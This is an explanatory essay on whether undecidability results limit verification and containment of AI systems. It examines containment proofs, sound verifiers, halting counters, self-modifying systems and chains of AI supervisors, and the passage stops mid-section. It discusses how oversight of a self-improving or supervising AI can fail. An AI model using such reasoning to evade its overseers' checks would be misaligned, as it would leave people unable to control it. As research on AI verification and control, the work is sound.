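# Do undecidability limits on verifying AI behaviour depend on the computing substrate?

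## The question and the ideas it needs

In mathematical logic and computer science, a yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, determining whether a given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, papers such as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) use both results to argue that no general procedure can verify an arbitrary AI system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of this argument back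 to Rice.

Turing and Rice proved their theorems about an idealised digital machine. An AI system runs on a physical substrate, the kind of system that does the computing, such as digital chips today and perhaps quantum devices, analog circuits or living cells later. The question is whether the limits Turing and Rice proved also apply to these physical systems. Some writers on alignment hold that quantum hardware changes nothing, because a faster machine does not make an undecidable question decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the claim for hardware in general, and denies that the impossibility is an "engineering hurdle awaiting better hardware". Others reply that an AI need not be a Turing machine, and that the theorems may no longer describe a system once it includes an analog circuit or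 a physical random number generator. Siegelmann (2003) offers a scholarly version of this reply, describing an analog neural network with "supra-Turing power" and proposing it as a natural model of neural computing.

The substrate could matter in the AI or in the verifier, the procedure that takes a description of a system and outputs a verdict on whether the system has some property. The answer also depends on whether the claim in dispute is a theorem of logic, a hypothesis about physics or an estimate of running time, because new hardware bears on each differently. Keeping these claims apart requires stating the theorems, which are short.

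### Turing machines and programs as data

A Turing machine is a finite set of rules working on an unlimited tape. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. At every step the machine is in one of finitely many states and reads one square. The rule for that state and symbol determines what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a halting state, it stops, and the string left on the tape is its output. Otherwise it runs forever. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that C programs and the other standard models of computation are formally equivalent to Turing machines, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable in what follows.

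A Turing machine's rules are finite, so they can be written as a string of symbols that a Turing machine can read. One program can therefore take another program's text, or its own, as input. Everyday software does this constantly, and so does any verifier that works from source code. Turing showed that there are universal machines, which take a description of any machine and an input, and simulate that machine running on that input.

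A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm always stops with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm stops with the right answer whenever that answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. The class of semi-decidable questions is called RE, for "recursively enumerable", and the class of their negations is called coRE. Whether a program halts is in RE, because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. Whether it runs forever is therefore in coRE.

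If a question and its negation are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable. An algorithm can run the two procedures side by side, one step of each in turn. One of them must eventually stop, and whichever does gives the answer.

### The halting problem

Suppose an algorithm H decides halting. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops, and it outputs "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not. One could then write a program D that takes p as input and runs H on the pair (p, p) to find out whether p stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no".

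D can be run on its own text, d. If H outputs yes for the pair (d, d), D loops forever on d, and if H outputs no, D stops on d, so H is wrong in both cases. D is just H with a simple step added at the end, so if H existed, D would too. Therefore H does not exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It applies however long H takes, so even an H that needed a billion years per program would run into the same contradiction. The argument does require H to be the same kind of program as the ones it tests, so it does not apply to an oracle, an imagined component that answers every halting question in one step. Because halting is in RE but not decidable, "runs forever" cannot be in RE, which means that no procedure, however long it runs, can confirm every case of a program that never stops.

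### Rice's theorem

A safety property is a requirement that some specified bad event never happens. A simple example is "never outputs FIRE", which a program satisfies if no input makes it output the word FIRE. Can a verifier decide, for every program, whether it has this property?

Suppose a verifier V could. Given any program p and input x, write a new program Q that ignores its own input and does two things:

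1. It simulates p running on x and throws away the result.
2. If that simulation ever stops, it outputs FIRE.

If p stops on x, then Q outputs FIRE on every input. If p runs forever on x, then Q never finishes its first step, so it outputs nothing. So Q has the property "never outputs FIRE" exactly when p does not stop on x. Q can be written mechanically from p and x, so running V on Q and reversing the answer would solve the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, so V does not exist.

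This argument hardly depends on the word FIRE. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. Let S be any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. We can assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks S, because otherwise we can use the negation of S, and an algorithm that decides one also decides the other. Let g be a program that has S, and let Q be the program that, on input y, first simulates p on x and then runs g on y. If p stops on x, Q computes what g computes, so it has S. If p does not stop on x, Q loops forever on every input, so it lacks S. An algorithm that decides S would therefore again decide halting. This proves Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

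*Rice's theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, derives the same result differently, using a fixed-point lemma. The lemma states that any computable way of rewriting programs leaves at least one program's behaviour unchanged. If S were decidable, a computable procedure could replace every program that has S with one particular program that lacks it, and every program that lacks S with one particular program that has it. This would change the behaviour of every program, which contradicts the lemma.

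The theorem has two limits that matter for everything built on it. First, it covers only semantic properties. Whether a machine has at most a hundred states is a question about its description, and one can settle it by counting. The second limit matters more. Fox stresses that the theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides the question for all programs, but we may still be able to decide it for particular programs. For example, we can see without a general method that a program whose only instruction is to output HELLO never outputs FIRE.

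### Violations show themselves, safety does not

"Never outputs FIRE" is undecidable, but a search can find any violation. The search runs the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so if any input leads to FIRE, the search finds it after a finite time. "Outputs FIRE on some input" is therefore in RE, and its negation, the safety property, is in coRE. The safety property is not also in RE, because it would then be decidable.

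Suppose the search has run for a year and found nothing. The program may be safe, or it may output FIRE tomorrow. A single violation refutes the property, as Gumbau Mezquita's definitions make explicit, but no finite period of good behaviour proves it.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies wrongly, and complete if it certifies every system that has the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound. No verifier for the safety property can be both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe programs. Such a verifier would stop with a certificate exactly when the program was safe, which would put the safety property in RE. By contrast, an alarm that eventually goes off for every violator and never for a safe program does exist, namely the search just described.

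Some requirements, such as "stops with an answer on every input", are even harder to verify because they are in neither RE nor coRE. No procedure can reliably confirm in finite time either that a program meets such a requirement or that it fails to.

### Three theses with one name

Everything so far is mathematics about Turing machines. Applying it to a data centre or a brain requires a further premise, and people often call three different premises "the Church–Turing thesis".

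The original Church–Turing thesis is about people. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rote, and Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, formulate the original claim as saying that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealised human computer can calculate. Turing argued for it from the clerk's limits. The clerk has finitely many states of mind, takes in a bounded number of symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time and shifts attention only a bounded distance along the paper. Further evidence is that the definitions of computability from Turing, Church, Kleene and Post, all available by 1936, turned out to pick out the same functions. Turing thought that the thesis could not be proved mathematically, though some later logicians disagree. No future hardware can refute it, because a device that solved the halting problem would not show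 that a clerk could do the same.

The physical Church–Turing thesis says that no physical device can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. Timpson (2006), in *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, argues that the thesis about clerks fixes the meaning of an informal notion, whereas the physical thesis is an empirical claim that could turn out false. *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025), written as a dialogue, gives an example of the two being confused. Two logicians had derived the Church–Turing thesis from axioms about computation. Peter Shor, who discovered the quantum factoring algorithm, objected that the axioms leave out probabilistic and quantum computation and so are false in the real world. That objection would be serious against a proof of the physical thesis, but it does not apply to a proof about rule-following clerks. The dialogue suggests, as a guess,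 that Shor had the physical thesis in mind.

For AI, the physical thesis matters most. Fox argues from the premise that an intelligent machine is a physical system. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system, quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So some Turing machine computes whatever function the intelligent machine computes, and one may treat the AI's program as a Turing machine. Fox acknowledges that the argument depends on physics, whose final laws nobody knows. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) goes further and treats the thesis as a family of claims, one for each physical theory, some of which may be true and others false.

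Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" against even a much stronger version of the thesis in the actual universe, but they consider it premature to assert that this version is true. For analog devices, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that no robust analog machine computes anything a Turing machine cannot. This claim depends heavily on the qualifier "robust".

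Adding random parts to a machine does not let it compute functions that a Turing machine cannot. No Turing machine can generate an endless random sequence of binary digits, but such a sequence is not a function that takes an input to a definite answer. Suppose a machine with a coin does compute a definite function, giving the right answer on each input with a probability above one half. An ordinary Turing machine can compute the same function, though more slowly, by working through the possible sequences of tosses until one answer accounts for more than half of the probability, and then outputting that answer.

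Even if the physical thesis were true, AI systems would not be easy to predict. Copeland and Shagrir give the example of the universal Turing machine. Each of its steps is computable, but no algorithm can determine in general whether it will halt. A universe in which every process is computable therefore still contains undecidable questions about those processes, so the undecidability of verification does not depend on exotic physics.

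### What quantum computers threaten

The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that an ordinary Turing machine, or one with a source of random bits, can simulate any reasonable physical model of computation with at most polynomial overhead, meaning that the slowdown grows no faster than some fixed power of the original running time. For an input of size n = 100, an algorithm with a polynomial running time of n² takes 10,000 steps, while one with an exponential running time of 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰.

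Quantum computers threaten this thesis but not the other two. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011) explains that anyone can simulate a quantum computer with pen and paper by multiplying matrices, though very inefficiently. The state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation is a rule for updating the list. The list becomes impractically long well before n reaches 100, but it is always finite, so a Turing machine can eventually finish the simulation. Commenters on *The Halting Problem and the Impossible Photocopier* also observe that people describe quantum computers in ordinary bits, so a version of the halting theorem still holds for them.

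The case against the extended thesis is strong but not conclusive. Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time, and no known classical algorithm does. Timpson takes this to refute the thesis, provided no efficient classical method exists, which nobody has proved. Rumours spread in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had found such a method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November. The case for a quantum advantage then grew stronger. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI at Anthropic, for the structured lattice problems behind some of the newer encryption standards. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, a little worse than polynomial, and its constants make it impractical for now. The algorithm makes solving these problems faster, but a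 classical machine could already solve them by exhaustive search, given an enormous amount of time.

There is also experimental evidence. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that programmable quantum devices have already done a task that existing classical computers cannot. The task, sampling the outputs of randomly chosen quantum circuits, has almost no practical use. Researchers have since simulated Google's first such experiment, from 2019, on classical machines, but not the larger later ones, which use up to 98 qubits. Hangleiter acknowledges that loopholes remain over scaling and verification, and that fewer than half of the colleagues in an informal poll seemed to agree that quantum advantage had been achieved.

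A few dissenters doubt that useful quantum computers are possible. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), Leonid Levin infers from the extended thesis that nobody can build such a machine, while Gil Kalai argues in the other direction, from the impossibility of the machine to the thesis. If they are right, the extended thesis holds, but the halting problem is undecidable whether or not quantum computers can be built.

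### Where real hardware departs from the model

Unlike a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, every real computer has finite memory. This removes the undecidability in principle, because a closed deterministic device with finite memory has only finitely many configurations and must eventually either stop or repeat a configuration. Checking them all may still be infeasible in practice.

Turing's model also assumes exact symbols, so the machine never misreads a 0 or a 1. An analog circuit holds a voltage, and a living cell holds a concentration of molecules. Both quantities can take any value in a range, and noise disturbs them. With unlimited precision, one such quantity could encode more information than any finite program text, but noise may leave a device unable to compute everything a Turing machine can.

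## How alignment arguments use undecidability

The best-known use of the halting problem in AI safety concerns containment, which means stopping a powerful AI from doing harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, kept the proof but narrowed the claim to "total containment". Later writers have relied on it. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites it as evidence that monitoring an AI cannot reliably detect harm.

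### The containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts according to its output. To contain it, a controller needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always stops, outputting TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. The controller blocks the run in the first case and allows it in the second. The argument grants that someone has already defined "harm" precisely, and then runs as follows:

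1. HaltHarm is a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I. It executes T on I and then runs HarmHumans, an explicit routine that harms people and finishes in finite time.
2. Executing T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine only rewrites its own tape. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
3. A working Harm procedure, applied to HaltHarm, would decide the halting problem. So no such procedure exists.
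4. A superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, its possible inputs include everything a universal machine can run, and its programming language contains HarmHumans.
5. Therefore containment is incomputable.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct. They repeat the proof that no verifier can decide the property "never outputs FIRE", with a harmful act in place of outputting FIRE.

Fox objects that containment may not be a semantic property. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then produce a harmless output. Its outputs would match those of a machine that never wrote the secret, so Rice's theorem does not settle whether a machine ever writes it. Fox leaves this question open but suspects it is still undecidable. His objection does little to weaken HaltHarm, whose proof does not use Rice's theorem. A program can simulate T on I in an encoding that avoids the secret, and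 write the secret on its tape only if the simulation halts, so no procedure can decide for every such program whether the secret ever appears.

### From every program to one AI

The conclusion in step 5 does not follow. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that a machine able to simulate every Turing machine is, for their purposes, a superset of the Turing machines, so the same undecidability applies to it. But being able to run every program does not mean that a machine has every effect on the world that those programs could have.

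An interpreter that takes T and I, executes T on I, and does nothing else meets every condition in step 4. It simulates a universal machine, it accepts all the inputs, and its language contains HarmHumans, which the interpreter never calls. By step 2, it is obviously harmless on every input, even though no procedure can determine in general whether it will stop.

What the theorem rules out depends on whether the program, the input or both can vary. If both are fixed, "does this program do harm on this input?" has a single answer, so either an algorithm that always outputs TRUE or one that always outputs FALSE is correct. Finding out which may be hard, but the undecidability of halting does not make it impossible.

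If the program is fixed and only the input varies, whether a procedure can identify the harmful inputs depends on the program. For the interpreter, the answer FALSE is correct for every input. No procedure can sort HaltHarm's harmful inputs from its harmless ones. An AI agent that executed any code it received and passed the results straight to real equipment would resemble HaltHarm. Rejecting that agent wouldn't require a decision procedure, since anyone could send it code that does harm immediately.

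CSER makes the same distinction by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The interpreter example suggests that even this restriction is unnecessary if the results of those subroutines cannot trigger harm. CSER also warns that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

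Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not belong to such a class, because it needs powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as input. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about what useful systems need, and the theorem does not support it.

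Their own example, the busy beaver, shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape among all machines with n states that eventually stop. No algorithm identifies busy beavers for every n. They acknowledge that this does not rule out settling the question for a given n, though the algorithms needed become more complex without limit as n grows. In 2021 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, and in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

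Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues for focusing on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution for the hardest case would also cover the easier ones. This is true of solutions, but an impossibility result for the hardest case does not show whether the easier ones can be solved. Yampolskiy grants that one can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* likewise concedes that the computational limits it cites are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

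### A verifier that can answer "unknown"

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" only if a control strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows all the others. This definition requires a correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The 2021 version adds that approximate methods remain possible, with a small but positive error rate. A verifier can also avoid dangerous errors entirely by not certifying any program whose safety it cannot determine.

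Suppose that in some programming language the instruction HarmHumans is the only way to harm anyone, and that programs cannot add instructions to themselves while running. A verifier W reads a program's text and returns "safe" if HarmHumans does not appear in it and "unknown" otherwise. W always stops, and it is sound because a program cannot execute an instruction it does not contain.

W certifies the interpreter described above. It does so without working out whether any of the machines that the interpreter might run will stop.

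A program could search through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and run HarmHumans if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that no such numbers exist (Fermat's Last Theorem), so the program is safe. W still returns "unknown" because the program's text contains HarmHumans.

A better verifier could also accept a formal proof that a program never reaches the dangerous instruction, and so certify the Fermat program. But no sound verifier that always stops can eliminate every "unknown". For any such verifier V, there is a program P that runs V on P's own text, then runs HarmHumans if V returns "safe" and does nothing otherwise. If V returned "safe", P would do harm and V would not be sound. So V returns "unknown", and P is a safe program that V cannot certify. One could add P to V as a special case, but the same construction would then produce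 a safe program that the new verifier cannot certify.

This matters less when the developer can change the program. A developer who receives "unknown" for the Fermat program can delete the call to HarmHumans and resubmit the program. The new version behaves identically, and W certifies it.

### Building a system so that it can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, develop this idea into a general proposal, first published in 2024 as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge function that returns whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a system satisfies this function, but a developer can start from a finite set of components that have the required property and combine them using only operations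 proved to preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems with that property. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture, a position they share with proposals for provably safe AI.

A feedforward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. The question is therefore decidable, but this method would take about 10³⁰¹ runs for a 1,000-bit input.

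Melo and colleagues prefer a filter. The system runs the network, applies the judge to its output, and replaces any rejected output with a fallback that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore always satisfies the judge, and nobody has to verify the network. The filter works only if the network always stops, a program can compute the judge, and every input has an acceptable fallback. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is then writing the judge.

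Loops can undo these guarantees. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so operators cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent places the model inside another loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000, and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine one by one. They also suggest a reward that falls with running time until the system gains nothing by continuing. This guarantees a stop only if the system really maximises that reward, which a verifier would have to establish.

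The paper also says that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable, which is too strong when inputs have no length limit. For example, a program can take a number n, simulate T on I for n steps, and output FIRE if T has stopped by then and OK if it has not. This program stops on every input, but it outputs FIRE for some n if and only if T stops on I. So no algorithm can decide whether a program ever outputs FIRE, even among programs that always stop. The counter avoids the problem if its limit, k steps, does not depend on the input. A machine can read at most k squares of its tape in k steps, so a verifier has only finitely many cases to check.

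A system with a fixed limit of this kind is also no longer Turing-complete, meaning that it cannot compute everything a Turing machine can. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that this is already true of deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. The obstacle to verifying these models is the amount of computation that verification requires. Turing-completeness is a more plausible assumption for an agent that can keep adding external storage and has no limit on its running time.

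Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting a system to finite hardware makes each configuration checkable but does not give one guarantee that covers all possible configurations. This is correct, but a developer who deploys one configuration needs a guarantee only for that one.

Some writers treat Turing-completeness as enough to create a verification problem. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave undecidably. The interpreter is as expressive as a program can be, and some questions about it are undecidable, but whether it harms anyone is decidable.

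### Unbounded inputs and the limits of testing

Agarwal argues that a verifier for systems with unlimited possible inputs cannot be sound, complete and tractable all at once, where "tractable" means that it runs in polynomial time. For Turing-complete systems, the computational part of the argument is Rice's theorem. For feedforward networks, it is that sound and complete verification is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

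The other part is about information, because a tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a family of systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests anywhere else cannot distinguish them. A sound verifier must then refuse both, including the aligned one. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, so more testing can reduce the problem but not remove it.

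Agarwal notes that unlimited computing power would not help here, because the verifier lacks information. If so, this limit applies to every substrate. But it applies only to a verifier that tests a system from outside, because one that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. Developers can usually read their own system's parameters, although reading a large network's parameters is far from understanding them.

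The verifier in Agarwal's own experiment does read the parameters. Agarwal trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer instead of single numbers, so one calculation gives a guaranteed lower bound on the output for a whole region of inputs. It certified a box covering 49% of the target region but returned "inconclusive" for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole region, its lower bound was only 0.0002. The network had reached 95% accuracy on a grid of points, so some of the larger boxes may have contained inputs for which the output was below 0.5. Like W, this verifier is sound and fast but does not always reach a verdict.

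### Systems that rewrite themselves

If a system can modify itself, a certificate for its current program may not cover later versions. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns any program x into a successor Φ(x). The central theorem states that, for many such rules, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status. It assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes, that a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Keeping the same status under Φ is then a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

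Gumbau Mezquita draws two stronger conclusions, neither of which follows from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. The second is that a system can be given lasting certification only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

The paper's example contradicts the first claim. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule that produces its successor keeps only the answer to input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is correct.

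For the second, suppose a program is safe if it always stops and never outputs 7, and each modification adds 2 to its output. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns the safe program that always outputs 5 into one that always outputs 7. But a program that always outputs 0 becomes one that always outputs 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. Every modification changes what the program computes, yet every version is safe because its output is even.

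The first conclusion is true for some rules. Suppose the rule adds HarmHumans to the end of a program. W certifies every program that lacks this instruction, but the successor does harm exactly when the original would have stopped, and no algorithm can decide this for every such program. A developer can restrict the rule so that a system may adopt a successor only after a fixed, sound verifier outside the system's control has certified it. Every version the system runs is then safe, but the system will have to forgo some safe improvements. It must also wait for each verdict because, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, a system that runs a new version during the check is acting without a certificate.

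### Supervisors for supervisors

A developer might instead use a chain of AIs, each supervising the one before it. Gumbau Mezquita directs this part of the argument at scalable oversight, a research programme in which weaker or comparable AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of that system's behaviour and can miss violations, while one strong enough to see everything is itself a general, self-modifying AI whose reliability someone must certify. Adding another supervisor to check that one doesn't solve the problem, because the last supervisor in the chain is always uncertified.

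W is a counterexample to the claim about weak supervisors. It only searches for a word, so it is much weaker than the interpreter, yet it certifies the interpreter for every input. Gumbau Mezquita's proof, much like Agarwal's argument about testing, assumes that a weak supervisor's verdict depends only on behaviour within a fixed set of inputs. A supervisor that reads the program is not limited in this way.

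The argument about strong supervisors assumes that each of them modifies itself, but the last one can be a small, fixed program that people have inspected. In proof-carrying code, for example, the AI must attach a formal proof of safety to each proposed action, and a simple program checks the proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that under this design the AI cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long for the checker. The regress is a more serious problem when one AI judges another without proofs, because a simple checker then cannot be the final supervisor.

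### What the theorems establish

Let C be a class of programs. Suppose a mechanical procedure can turn any Turing machine T and input I into a program in C that causes a specified bad event exactly when T halts on I. Then no Turing machine can halt on every program in C and correctly output whether that program ever causes the event. Nor can a Turing machine certify exactly the programs in C that never cause the event, even if it may run forever on the others.

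Undecidability does not rule out a correct certificate for any particular program in C, or a sound verifier that certifies many of them. A different substrate could change the result by changing either the class C, which describes what the AI might do, or the requirement that the verifier be a Turing machine.

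## Why a stronger machine cannot verify its own kind

Suppose a new substrate let us build a computer that solves the halting problem. Nobody knows how to build one, but Turing introduced such machines in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) and proved in about a page that they cannot solve the halting problem for machines of their own kind.

### Oracle machines

An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra kind of step. It writes a question on its tape and enters a special state, and an oracle's yes-or-no answer determines its next state. The oracle correctly answers every instance of one fixed problem. Turing declined to discuss how it works, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". The rest of the device is ordinary, and its rules are finite, so one can still write them out as text. The text specifies when the machine consults the oracle, but not what the oracle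 will answer.

A machine with a halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program stops on any given input. It could also settle some famous mathematical problems with one query. For example, it could settle Fermat's Last Theorem by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops. Turing's own oracle was stronger. It answered questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that R(x, y)?", where R is a condition that an ordinary program can check. Turing put the Riemann hypothesis in this form.

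### The diagonal argument with an oracle

Let A be any oracle, and call a program that may consult it an A-program. Suppose some A-program H decides halting for all A-programs. The proof from the ordinary case then carries over line by line:

1. Write a program D that takes a program text p and runs H on the pair (p, p). Whenever H would consult the oracle, D consults it.
2. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever. If H outputs "no", D stops.
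3. D is itself an A-program, so it has a finite text, d.
4. Run D on d. Whatever H outputs for the pair (d, d), D does the opposite, so H is wrong and cannot exist.

This argument holds whatever A answers. *The arithmetic hierarchy* (Hadzilacos, 2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, proves the theorem for every oracle. It also proves the stronger result that no A-program can confirm every case in which an A-program runs forever, even if the checking program is allowed to run forever when the program it checks halts.

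A halting oracle can still be right about every ordinary program, because D is not an ordinary program. D uses the oracle, so the oracle doesn't answer whether D stops on d.

Turing's version of the argument concerned machines that print binary digits. Suppose an oracle machine could determine, from any oracle machine's description, whether that machine prints infinitely many digits. Another oracle machine could then go through all the descriptions in order, keep the ones that pass, and print as its nth digit the opposite of the nth digit of the nth machine kept. This machine prints infinitely many digits, so it is itself one of the machines kept, say the Kth. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no oracle machine can perform the test.

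Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, adds that the counterexample is the same for every oracle. A fixed mechanical rule turns the text of any proposed verifier into the text of a program on which that verifier fails, without using any information about the oracle. Someone given a verifier based on unknown physics could therefore use its text alone to write a program that defeats it.

### A ladder of halting problems

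The argument produces a ladder of ever harder halting problems. Ordinary Turing machines are on rung 0. Machines on rung 1 have an oracle for the halting problem of rung 0, machines on rung 2 have an oracle for the halting problem of rung 1, and so on. The machines on each rung can decide halting for every program on the rungs below, but not for every program on their own rung. The step from an oracle A to the halting problem for programs that use A is called the Turing jump, and that halting problem is written A′.

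The ladder never ends, though Hadzilacos points out that it could have ended after one step if a halting oracle had made a machine all-powerful. Even if one combines the oracles from all the finite rungs into a single oracle, the machines that use it still cannot decide their own halting problem, because the proof works for any oracle A.

Sifnaios considers a verifier that must correctly decide, for every A-program, whether it produces a specified output. An oracle for A′, which is one jump above A, is sufficient to build this verifier, and no weaker oracle is enough.

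*Hypercomputation*, Ord's survey of machines that could compute more than Turing machines, concludes that Turing's negative result depends on physics and is weaker for it. That holds for the claim that no device can decide halting for ordinary programs, which would be false if physics allowed a halting oracle. But the claim that no kind of machine can decide halting for its own kind does not depend on physics. The diagonal argument applies to whichever machines physics allows people to build, provided they meet the few conditions it relies on.

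### Rice's theorem on every rung

Rice's theorem also holds for programs with access to any given oracle A. If some of these programs have a semantic property and others lack it, none of them can decide, for every such program, whether it has that property.

The proof for ordinary programs also works when every program in it can consult a halting oracle. So no machine with a halting oracle can decide, for every machine with the same oracle, whether that machine ever outputs FIRE.

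A better oracle does not remove every "unknown" either. If a sound verifier that always stops is an A-program, then another A-program can run the verifier on its own code and do harm only if it is certified safe. Certification would make this program harmful, so the verifier cannot certify it, even though it is safe.

### Lawvere's theorem

These proofs use three facts about machines:

- Every machine has a finite description that other machines can take as input.
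- One machine can run another as part of its own operation, as D runs H.
- A machine can reverse a result, as D does when it stops after a "no" and loops after a "yes".

The mathematician F. William Lawvere found the general form of the argument in 1969. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006), a reprint with a new commentary, states it in category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures. The general form covers Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members, Russell's paradox and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) restates it with ordinary sets and functions and shows that the halting problem is another instance.

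Let T be a set of machines and Y the set of things a machine can do. Let f(t, s) be what machine s does when given the description of machine t. Let α be a function from Y to Y such that α(y) is never equal to y. Define g(t) = α(f(t, t)), which always differs from what t does when given its own description.

The theorem states that no machine in T behaves like g. Suppose that some machine s did, so that f(t, s) = g(t) for every t. Taking t = s gives f(s, s) = g(s) = α(f(s, s)), which contradicts the assumption that α always changes its input.

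For the halting problem, Y has two members, "stops" and "runs forever", and α swaps them. According to the theorem, no program stops on exactly the texts of programs that run forever when given their own text. If H existed, D would be such a program.

The theorem also explains why a universal machine can exist. A program can run any other program and reverse its answer from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, but if the second program runs forever, so does the first. "Runs forever" is therefore a fixed point, a result that the reversal leaves unchanged, and this prevents the contradiction. A halting decider would remove the fixed point, because D could then stop whenever the other program does not.

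*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) divides arguments of this kind into a representation hypothesis and a diagonal calculation. The calculation is always the same and involves no tape, symbol or unit of time, so only the representation hypothesis needs checking for a new substrate. Even that hypothesis can be weak. As Yanofsky notes, it is enough that the machines would represent g, rather than every function from T to Y.

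### What a substrate would have to lack

A kind of machine escapes the argument only if it lacks one of the three abilities listed above. Each escape has a cost.

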